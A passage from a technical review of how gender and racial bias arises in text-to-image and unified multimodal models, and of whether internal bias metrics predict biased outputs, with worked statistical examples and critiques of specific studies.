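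Even if the count were sound, the result would add little to what the pictures already show, because the decoder computes each picture from the tokens. If 95% of the pictures for a neutral prompt show men, then 95% of its token sequences decode to men, and those sequences will resemble the ones from the male prompt. The comparison does make it unlikely that the decoder turns gender-neutral tokens into men. But VILA-U's language model does the work of both the text encoder and the denoiser in Stable Diffusion, so attributing the bias to the language model doesn't establish whether it arises when the model processes the word "professor" or when it generates the image tokens. The abstract of the NeurIPS version is more cautious and describes the language model as apparently "a primary origin" of the bias.

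### Different results in BLIP3-o and Harmon

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, reached other conclusions about two other unified models. In BLIP3-o, the language model produces embeddings, a projection layer converts them into the form a denoiser needs, and the denoiser draws the picture. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the projection layer. To test it, they compared a neutral prompt with a stereotypical one ("a male doctor") and a counter-stereotypical one ("a female doctor"), and calculated

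$$R = \frac{\text{distance(neutral, counter-stereotypical)}}{\text{distance(neutral, stereotypical)}}$$

before and after the projection. Dividing the later value by the earlier one gives the distortion. Because $R$ is a ratio of distances at the same stage, this comparison avoids some of the trouble with units that affects raw differences in cosine similarity.

For doctors, $R$ rose from 1.07 to 1.49, a distortion of 1.39. The distortion was above 1 for all ten occupations tested and also averaged 1.39. This is the clearest internal evidence of amplification in a unified model, but all ten are jobs usually associated with men, such as electrician and carpenter, so the projection might simply move every neutral prompt towards "male". Testing nurses would distinguish this from amplification, since a general shift towards "male" would give a distortion below 1 for a job associated with women.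 $R$ was already slightly above 1 before the projection for all ten occupations, so the language model leaned the same way.

The evidence that the other parts have little bias is weaker. Zhao and colleagues report a bias below 0.06 in BLIP3-o's text and image encoders. For the text encoder, only the average is below 0.06, and four of the ten occupations have higher association scores. "Machinist" has a similarity of 0.094 to male words and −0.020 to female ones, a difference of 0.114.

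They also found that differently worded prompts for the same concept, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "generate an image of a man who is a doctor", produced embeddings with a similarity of about 0.97, which is why they call the language model a "lazy commander". But a good text encoder should represent prompts with the same meaning similarly. The result would suggest a stereotype only if the embeddings for "male doctor" and "female doctor" were almost as similar to each other.

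Zhao and colleagues attribute Harmon's bias to its decoder, which builds the picture over many steps. They measured how far the unfinished picture leaned along a male-female direction and found that the lean grew quickly in the first ten steps. This growth may only reflect the picture taking shape. If 90% of the pictures show men at every step, and men score 0.1 and women −0.1 early on but 1 and −1 later, the average rises from 0.08 to 0.8 even though the share of men never changes.

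These results don't contradict those for VILA-U, because the three models have different parts. Predicting image tokens one at a time doesn't seem to cause a large imbalance by itself. LlamaGen, which works this way but is not a unified model, had a gender disparity of 0.58 in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, where a higher score means less balance. The seven unified models scored from 0.75 to 0.98. LlamaGen and the unified models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show what made the unified models worse.

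### Fair answers and unbalanced pictures

A unified model can avoid a stereotype in its answers but still show it in the images it generates. Liu and colleagues gave models an empty image and asked for the gender of a person in a given occupation, with "male", "female" and "unknown" as options. Most models usually chose a gender. Janus often did not, but the images it generated had a gender score of 0.87. Liu and colleagues call this "partial alignment".

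A model that declines to answer may still associate gender with the job. Training may have taught it when to answer "unknown" without changing anything that affects the images it generates. Both measurements are output metrics, so they can't show what the two tasks share internally.

Liu and colleagues tested the connection by training VILA-U further. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate images with equal numbers of each group, and trained VILA-U either to recognise the groups or to generate these images from neutral prompts. The table shows the versions meant to correct gender bias.

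| Change to VILA-U | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Prompt asks for diversity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Training to recognise the groups | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Training to draw balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus a balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Training on recognition barely reduced bias in the generated images. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary training on balanced images, and balancing gender left the racial skew unchanged.

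The preference loss in the last row penalises the model for finding a picture of one group more likely than a picture of another. If $OR$ is the ratio of the odds that the model gives the two pictures, the loss is

$$\log\left[1 + \left(\frac{OR}{1 + OR} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

It is 0 when the odds are equal and about 0.15 when one picture's odds are nine times the other's.

Models that only answer questions can also be less fair with pictures than with text. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested 23 models on questions whose correct answer was "unknown", such as which of two people was the secretary. When a picture replaced the text description of the two people, the share of "unknown" answers fell in every model, by an average of 29 percentage points. The models could recognise the people's attributes 90% to 95% of the time, so poor recognition didn't cause the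 drop.

### System prompts

When a language model serves as the text encoder, it usually receives the user's request together with a system prompt, which is a fixed instruction from the developer. SANA's developers instruct the model to write a more detailed description with specific colours, shapes and textures, while Qwen-Image's instruct it to describe the objects and background. Neither instruction mentions gender, but Park and colleagues suspected that they lead the language model to fill in details about people.

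Park and colleagues first compared generators with and without a language model on 1,024 prompts, using fairness discrepancy rescaled from 0 to 1. When the model InternVL3 labelled the pictures, four generators without a language model scored 0.81 to 0.84, while SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image scored 0.86 and 0.87. They conclude that language models consistently increase bias, but their own checks weaken this claim. When GPT-4o labelled the pictures instead, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no such language model, scored 0.886 and SANA scored 0.859. When they changed the age categories, SANA scored lower than two of the four generators without a language model.

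*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) provides a partial counterexample. Only two of eight generators produced a fairly even gender split in neutral faces, and one of them was Kolors, which Park and colleagues classify as based on a language model. However, the prompts for those faces did not name occupations.

Park and colleagues calculated an association score for each occupation's text embedding, using six male words and six female ones. Removing the system prompt weakened the associations. In a related measurement, similarity was 0.712 to male terms and 0.682 to female terms with the system prompt, and 0.705 and 0.692 without it, so the gap fell from 0.030 to 0.013.

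Park and colleagues also had the language model continue the prompt in words, which often produced gendered descriptions of people whose gender the prompt had left open. These descriptions agreed with the pictures on demographic attributes in 64% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, because if 80% of the descriptions and 90% of the pictures were of men, they would agree on gender 74% of the time by chance. Most of these generators never use such text, because the denoiser receives activations. Park and colleagues therefore treat the text as a diagnostic and not as a copy of what the denoiser receives.

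Removing the system prompt tests its causal effect on the images, which was small. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA, although SANA's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The default system prompt therefore explains only a small part of the bias, even though it had a visible effect on the embeddings.

A different system prompt can reduce bias more. In FairPro, a method by Park and colleagues, the language model predicts which stereotypes a request might trigger and writes a new system prompt for that request. The table shows the results for prompts that name only an occupation.

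| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default, with the user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed instruction to be fair made both generators slightly worse. FairPro helped, but the images were still far from balanced. Park and colleagues use three gender categories, and if all three count towards the target, even an equal split between men and women scores 0.5. In that case, FairPro's gender results over all 1,024 prompts imply that the majority gender's share fell from about 95% to 87% in Qwen-Image and from about 94% to 84% in SANA.

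### Prompt rewriters

A prompt rewriter is easier to examine than a text encoder because its output is ordinary text. Park and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to expand 256 occupation prompts. It described "a home health aide" as a woman in her late forties and gave a cab driver a "weathered face" and the pronoun "his".

Bias scores were higher for the expanded prompts in all six generators with published figures. Scores rose more in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (from 0.773 to 0.861) than in Qwen-Image (from 0.848 to 0.881). But each occupation had only one expansion, which the generator used for all ten pictures. If that expansion contains "his", all ten pictures will probably show men, even if the rewriter would have written "her" in half of its other attempts. A service that writes a new expansion for each request could produce more variety.

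An auditor could instead rewrite the same neutral prompt many times and count the genders in the text. Let $r_m$ be the share of rewritten prompts that specify a man, $r_0$ the share that leave gender open, and $p$ the share of men that the generator draws from those open prompts. If the generator follows explicit gender words, the share of men in the pictures is

$$r_m + r_0\,p$$

If 40% of the prompts specify a man, 10% a woman and 50% neither, and a share $p$ = 0.8 of the pictures from that last group show men, then men make up 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 80% of all the pictures. Every quantity here is a share of prompts or pictures, unlike a cosine difference, but $p$ may depend on what else the rewriter adds.

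Prompt rewriting can also be used to try to reduce bias. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) tested this on DALL-E, Midjourney and a Stability AI model. For occupations, the settings became more diverse, but biases in who appeared remained. A remedy can also make the picture less faithful to the request, so *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) uses another model to check whether a corrected picture still shows what the original prompt described.

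### Preference training and safety filters

Developers can train a generator further on people's preferences between pictures. Some use a reward model, which learns to predict those preferences, while direct preference optimisation, which Liu and colleagues adapted for their balanced loss, does without one. The formula they start from links the reward $r$ of a picture $y$ to its probability before training ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and after it ($\pi$). Rearranged, it is

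$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A small preference for one group can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a generator draws 60% of doctors as men, so the odds of a man are 1.5 to 1, and the reward is higher by $\beta$ for pictures of male doctors. Training multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7, which gives 4.1 to 1, or 80% men. Real training only approximates this formula, and the example doesn't show that any particular set of preferences has such a gap. Researchers with access to a reward model could look for a gap by scoring pictures of men and women that otherwise match. If they also have the generator from before and after preference training, they can compare the share of men each version draws.

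Filters can change the balance of identities in the output by blocking finished pictures or by stopping the generator from drawing them. Smith and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for filters that suppress certain identities, and cite a system that refused to make a photograph of a person with bipolar disorder. If a generator draws equal numbers of men and women but a filter blocks 20% of the women and 5% of the men, 54% of the remaining pictures show men. An auditor who ignores refusals would attribute the difference to the generator.

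### The generators people use

Most of the models whose internals researchers have examined are not the ones people use. *EmergencyBias* (August 2026) tested seven leading generators on emergency scenes that did not specify the people's attributes. Two had open weights (FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512) and five were closed (FLUX.2-pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, GPT-Image-1.5, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5). The person in danger was usually a man, as was the nearest bystander. The two open generators had the highest overall bias scores, about 37, and Gemini had the lowest, 17.55.

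The experiments described so far cover only some systems related to these. Park and colleagues studied an earlier Qwen-Image, Zaleska and colleagues steered a version of FLUX, and Kim and colleagues measured the effect of guidance in FLUX.2. It is uncertain whether those results hold for the closed versions, since a company can change the text encoder, the rewriter or the preference training without publishing the details. The low score for Gemini could come from its training, a rewriter that adds diversity, or something else.

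Outsiders can still test a system with closed weights by varying the request and counting the results. Pairs of prompts that differ only in a group's name can reveal unequal refusals. If the service returns its rewritten prompt, auditors can apply the calculation for rewriters. They can also change the account. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* reports that when a politician was requested using a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. Information outside the prompt can evidently affect the picture, so auditors should record the account and location along with the prompt.

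Testing a company's text model for bias is not a reliable substitute for testing its image generator. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with image models from the same families. The text models produced biased stories about as often as the image models produced biased photographs, but they produced neutral results at a rate closer to that of the image models' storyboards. An auditor who tested only the text model, or only single photographs, could miss biases that appear when the generator illustrates a story.

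## Whether internal scores predict biased outputs

An auditor with access to a generator's weights can compute many internal scores, but these are useful only if they help predict the system's outputs. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly on language models, medical classifiers and CLIP. They compute an internal score and an output metric for many models or inputs, then calculate the correlation between the two. The results range from below zero to above 0.9.

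### Association scores in language applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They needed embeddings with different amounts of bias, so they changed the bias in two ways:

- Before training, they removed sentences from the training text. Removing stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the bias, and removing counter-stereotypical ones increases it.
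- After training, they moved the word vectors. Pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" reduces the bias, and doing the opposite increases it.

They then trained applications on each set of embeddings. One application performed coreference resolution, which here means working out which person a pronoun refers to. Its output metric was the difference in precision or recall between sentences that fit an occupational stereotype and sentences that contradict it. Other applications detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and they compared the performance of these applications on tweets about different groups.

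Tests on hundreds of trained models found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and output bias. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings but absent with fastText, which builds word vectors from parts of words. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with the WEAT score when the researchers had adjusted the word vectors directly but fell when they had changed the training text, so a lower WEAT score could mean either less or more output bias.

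In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two metrics had measured different stereotypes. For example, one standard WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference sentences are about physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of embeddings, using both the standard lists and words taken from each application's data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the output gaps.

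| Application | Standard word lists | Words from the application's data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference. However, Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT can track a bias that researchers have changed through the same words, but not how well it would compare unmodified embeddings. A low score didn't guarantee fairness either, since the application still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 when WEAT was zero.

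Matching made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the classifier depends on more than the positions of individual words in the embedding space. Coreference resolution depends more directly on the link between an occupation and a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures.

Results for newer language models are similarly mixed. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 of them and found that internal and output metrics don't necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched metrics and noisy data. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the 19 had been debiased, so they may have been too similar in bias for a correlation to appear. With only 19 models, a correlation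 must also exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. More recently, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reached the negative conclusion in its title.

### Description length and hidden bias

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) found that a probe's description length predicted biased outputs better than an association test did. They trained the language model RoBERTa to resolve coreference and to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They trained some versions on the original data and others on data with less gender bias, for example with names and gendered words removed or with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

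The internal score, compression, is the number of bits needed to encode the gender labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. In the earlier example of 1,000 faces, encoding the labels with a probe on layer A took 237 bits, so layer A's compression would be 1,000/237 = 4.2. With a probe on layer B, it took 661 bits, which gives 1.5. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

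The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in an output gap that each internal score explains. For the columns marked "retrained", Orgad and colleagues froze the language model and trained a new final layer on the original data.

| Task and output gap | Compression | Compression, retrained | Association test | Association test, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
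| Coreference, recall | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Occupations, recall | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Compression was the better predictor in every row, but before retraining it explained almost none of the output bias in the occupation task. This may be because a model can retain gender information that its outputs barely reflect. One measure of output bias, the correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its share of women, was 0.76 for the ordinary model but only 0.32 for a model trained on equal numbers of men and women. Yet compression was nearly as high in the balanced model (3.57) as in the ordinary one (4.12), which suggested that most of the gender information was still there. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the balanced model's final layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

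This is a good argument for internal metrics, because someone who checked only the output metric would have concluded that the problem was largely solved. It matters when developers reuse a debiased model for a new task.

The $R^2$ values warrant some caution because each task had ten training runs per version of the data but only four versions, so the correlations mostly reflect differences among four groups. Compression also has no value that corresponds to zero bias. In the occupation task, an untrained RoBERTa scored 5.61, higher than the ordinary trained model. The score is therefore useful for comparing versions of one model on the same data, but a single value doesn't show whether a model is biased.

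Probe results also depend on the choice of data. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) measured the compression of the occupation models on coreference sentences instead of biographies. This measurement explained only 2.5% of the variation in an output metric, whereas the original measurement had explained 20% before retraining and 57% after it.

Output metrics can be just as sensitive. For one occupation classifier, the correlation between the precision gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.71 on the original test data. When Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test data by gender, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. An internal score could therefore agree with the measured output bias on one test set and disagree with it on another.

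### Demographic encoding in medical images

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* provides the best evidence from image classifiers. It trained 3,456 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. It then froze each model and used a probe to measure how strongly the model encoded an attribute such as age or race. To measure bias in the outputs, it compared how often each group received the kind of error that could delay treatment, such as a missed disease.

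They report correlations between encoding and this gap for five combinations of task and attribute:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but their p-values imply that each is based on only about 24 to 34 models, not 3,456. The models also differed in their training settings, which may have affected both encoding and fairness.

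The result is compatible with Glocker and colleagues' finding that even an untrained network encodes race. A single network's high probe score doesn't show that it uses race. But among networks trained for the same task on the same data, those with higher scores may still tend to have larger gaps.

How strongly a model encoded an attribute also helped predict its fairness at other hospitals. The researchers chose models using only the original data and tested them on five external datasets, in 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Fair outputs on the original data often did not carry over to other datasets, and in five of 16 combinations, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

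Interventions also suggest that demographic encoding contributes to biased outputs. Training with an adversary that discourages this encoding gave the smallest average gap on the external data. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering medical images during training reduced the detection of race and improved fairness. Both methods change more than the encoding, so the results support a causal link but don't isolate the encoding's effect.

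### Association scores and image retrieval

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, report an average correlation of 0.83 between association scores and bias in retrieval. They tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. Take 1,000 face images of one group, such as Black women.
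2. For each image, calculate whether its embedding is closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones.
3. Let the model retrieve the 500 closest texts from about 20,000 and average how positive people had rated their words.
4. Correlate the two results over the 1,000 images.

The correlation is high partly because both results come from the same cosine similarities. An image that lies nearer to positive words will usually retrieve more of them. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship is not trivial because its strength varies between groups. For BLIP-2, for example, one correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for White women. But a check with no social groups, in which pleasant pictures retrieved pleasant words and vice versa, gave an average correlation of 0.86. The method therefore seems to measure mainly how consistently a model uses its embeddings.

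The 114 analyses include 42 such baseline checks, which leaves 72 analyses of bias, all on the same three models. Each correlation compares images or texts within one model, so it doesn't show that models with higher association scores produce more biased results.

The earlier study of 131 CLIP models by Ghate and colleagues compared the models' bias scores with their performance on image tasks. Better models tended to associate men more closely with pleasantness in two of the four versions of the gender test (correlations of −0.51 and −0.27, where a positive score favours women). The study did not compare the scores with biased behaviour, so these correlations don't show whether the models treated men and women differently in any task.

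### Why the correlations differ

Internal scores predicted biased outputs well when the internal and output metrics used the same words or images and the output depended directly on the embeddings. Retrieval is the most direct case, since it only compares embeddings. A hate speech detector has more layers between the embeddings and the output, and those layers can strengthen an association in the embeddings or not use it.

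The range of models matters as well, because random variation hides small differences. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of the variation in two scores that reflect real differences and not noise, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Katô and Miyao deliberately increased and reduced bias, which makes the real differences larger and the correlation easier to detect. An auditor who compares finished products may have to detect much smaller differences.

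Text-to-image systems are a difficult case because a denoiser lies between the text embedding and the picture. Most of the evidence compares occupations within one generator rather than comparing many generators. *LightFair* found a relationship between distance and imbalance over 80 occupations, though its distance already used the generated pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between attention overlap and gender imbalance over 20 occupations. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompt, the gender gap in their embedding measurement fell by more than half, but the bias in the pictures hardly changed.

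### Errors in the labels of generated faces

These comparisons also assume that researchers know how biased the pictures are. For a generator, they usually rely on a classifier to label each face, and its mistakes change the result. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a formula for this. If $p$ is the true share of men, and the classifier correctly labels a share $\alpha_m$ of the men and $\alpha_w$ of the women, the expected measured share of men is

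$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_m + (1-p)(1-\alpha_w)$$

Suppose 90% of the people in the pictures are men and the classifier is right 95% of the time for each gender. It correctly labels 85.5% of the pictures as men and mislabels another 0.5%, which show women, as men. The measured share of men is 86%, so the generator looks less biased than it is. Even a generator that draws only men would appear to draw 5% women.

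Unequal classifier accuracy can also make an unbiased generator appear biased. If a generator draws equal numbers of men and women, but the classifier correctly classifies 99% of the men and 85% of the women, the measured share of men is 57%.

Teo and colleagues checked classifier-based estimates of bias against hand labels for about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the images from StyleGAN2, one of the face generators. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy put it at 53.2%, which looks almost balanced.

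The better classifier's 95% confidence interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8%, which excluded the true value. The interval covered only sampling error, so more pictures would have narrowed it without bringing it closer to the true value. Teo and colleagues also note that the relative improvements reported for some methods of making generators fairer ranged from 0.32% to 2.35%. In their own tests on the face generators, classifier error alone distorted the measured share by at least 4.98%.

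Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\alpha_w)}{\alpha_m + \alpha_w - 1}$$

With the figures from the first example, this gives (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90, the correct value. For StyleGAN2, the correction raised the better classifier's estimate from 61.0% to 63.8%.

The correction works only if the classifier's accuracies are right for the pictures under study. Teo and colleagues found that accuracy on real photographs was a good approximation for their portraits, but it might not be for small, hidden or stylised faces. The correction also can't recover faces that a classifier never detects, as happened with most of the Native American faces in the FairFace example. Researchers still rely on such classifiers. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), for example, used one trained on the FairFace dataset to label gender and race in pictures from FLUX.

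### Assigning gender and race from appearance

A more basic objection is that a face doesn't establish a person's gender or race. For their retrieval experiments, Ghate and colleagues chose photographs of people who had described their own gender and race, partly because FairFace lacks self-reported labels. A generated face has no real person behind it to give such a description, so the "true share of men" in Teo and colleagues' formula can only mean the share that human annotators would label as men.

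A classifier with two categories also labels every androgynous face as a man or a woman, so an audit based on it can't detect whether a generator ever depicts nonbinary people. Orgad and colleagues name the same problem as a major limitation of their language experiments and describe their binary labels as "trans-exclusive".

Appearance still matters for stereotyping because viewers see only the picture. If every picture of a doctor looks like a man, the generator reinforces a stereotype even though the people pictured don't exist. But viewers in different places may disagree about what they see, especially about race. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting apparent gender or race, letting annotators answer "unclear" and publishing how often they disagree. If annotators label 60 of 100 pictures as men, 30 as women and 10 as unclear, the share of men could be from 60% to 70%, depending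 on how the researchers count the unclear ones.

Comparing features inside the generator doesn't require a classifier, but the objection still applies because the researcher has to define each group, usually with a word in the prompt.

### Tests for a metric in a multistage system

Because the correlations vary so much and the labels are uncertain, a new metric for a multistage generator should pass several tests before anyone relies on it.

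Researchers should plant a known bias in a single component and check that the metric detects it there. For example, they could train the text encoder to associate "baker" with "man" to varying degrees and leave the denoiser unchanged. A score for the text encoder should rise with the amount of bias, while a score for what the denoiser adds should stay about the same, even though the pictures become more biased. They would then repeat the test with the bias planted in the denoiser. A score that rises in both tests can detect bias but can't show which component contains it.

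The result should also hold when the random seed, the prompt wording or the encoder used for measurement changes. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that internal metrics for language models often disagree when researchers use different sentence templates or embeddings. Output metrics also depend on such choices. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labelled images from Stable Diffusion, women made up 22.6% of the faces for the prompt "one person" and 54.8% for "a person".

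Such differences between prompts must be part of the uncertainty interval. Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures for each of 20 prompts. The share of men varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and individual pictures for one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{20} + \frac{0.4^2}{2000}} \approx 0.046$$

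Treating all 2,000 pictures as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.01, which is far too small if the conclusion is meant to cover other prompts. Adding prompts would reduce the uncertainty, while adding pictures per prompt would barely change it. For an internal score, the researcher can repeatedly resample the prompts and seeds, recalculate the score each time and report the range. The researcher also needs to account for classifier error separately.

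Finally, changing the quantity the metric measures should change the generated images, and by more than a random change of the same size. In a small language model, *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that altering gender bias in the input embeddings changed bias in downstream tasks. The evidence has to come from the outputs, because when researchers train a model to reduce a score, a lower score shows only that the training worked.

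### Which metrics have passed

No generator metric described so far has a published result for bias planted in one known component. The table summarises the main evidence, and a dash means no clear result.

| Metric and where researchers tested it | Planted bias | Stability and uncertainty | Agreement with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Ratio, classifiers | Passed in small experiments, near chance on 6,000 networks | Threshold depends on the architecture | – |
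| Attention-IoU, classifiers | Passed on Waterbirds | Similar on a second architecture, but unreliable on faces | – |
| TCAV, classifiers | Passed with captions, but confused correlated concepts | Can change between layers; α-TCAV reduces sampling error | Agreed with removing the captions |
| Compression, language models | Partly tracked changes to the training data | Failed on mismatched data | Indicated that bias could return after retraining |
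| WEAT, word embeddings | Passed for coreference with matched words, failed for hate speech | Depends on the word list | Depends on the task |
| Diffusion Bias and Bias Amplification, generators | – | Bias Amplification is unstable near a text score of zero | – |
| Attention overlap, generators | – | – | Failed when Fair Diffusion balanced the pictures |
| Text and image distances, generators | – | Depend on CLIP | Partly passed: adjusting the distances reduced imbalance |
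| Probes on denoiser layers, generators | – | Unreliable in early steps | Passed: the best layers steered better than random ones |
| DiffLens feature ranking, generators | – | – | Passed: top-ranked features changed the gender balance |

Probes and DiffLens, the two metrics that did best in generators, passed a test of control by identifying places where researchers can change who appears in the picture. As the example with doctors showed, the bias may have begun elsewhere, so the test with planted bias is still needed.

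Liu and colleagues could have tested their conclusion about VILA-U directly by deliberately adding a bias to the language model or the decoder and checking whether their method correctly identified which one contained it.
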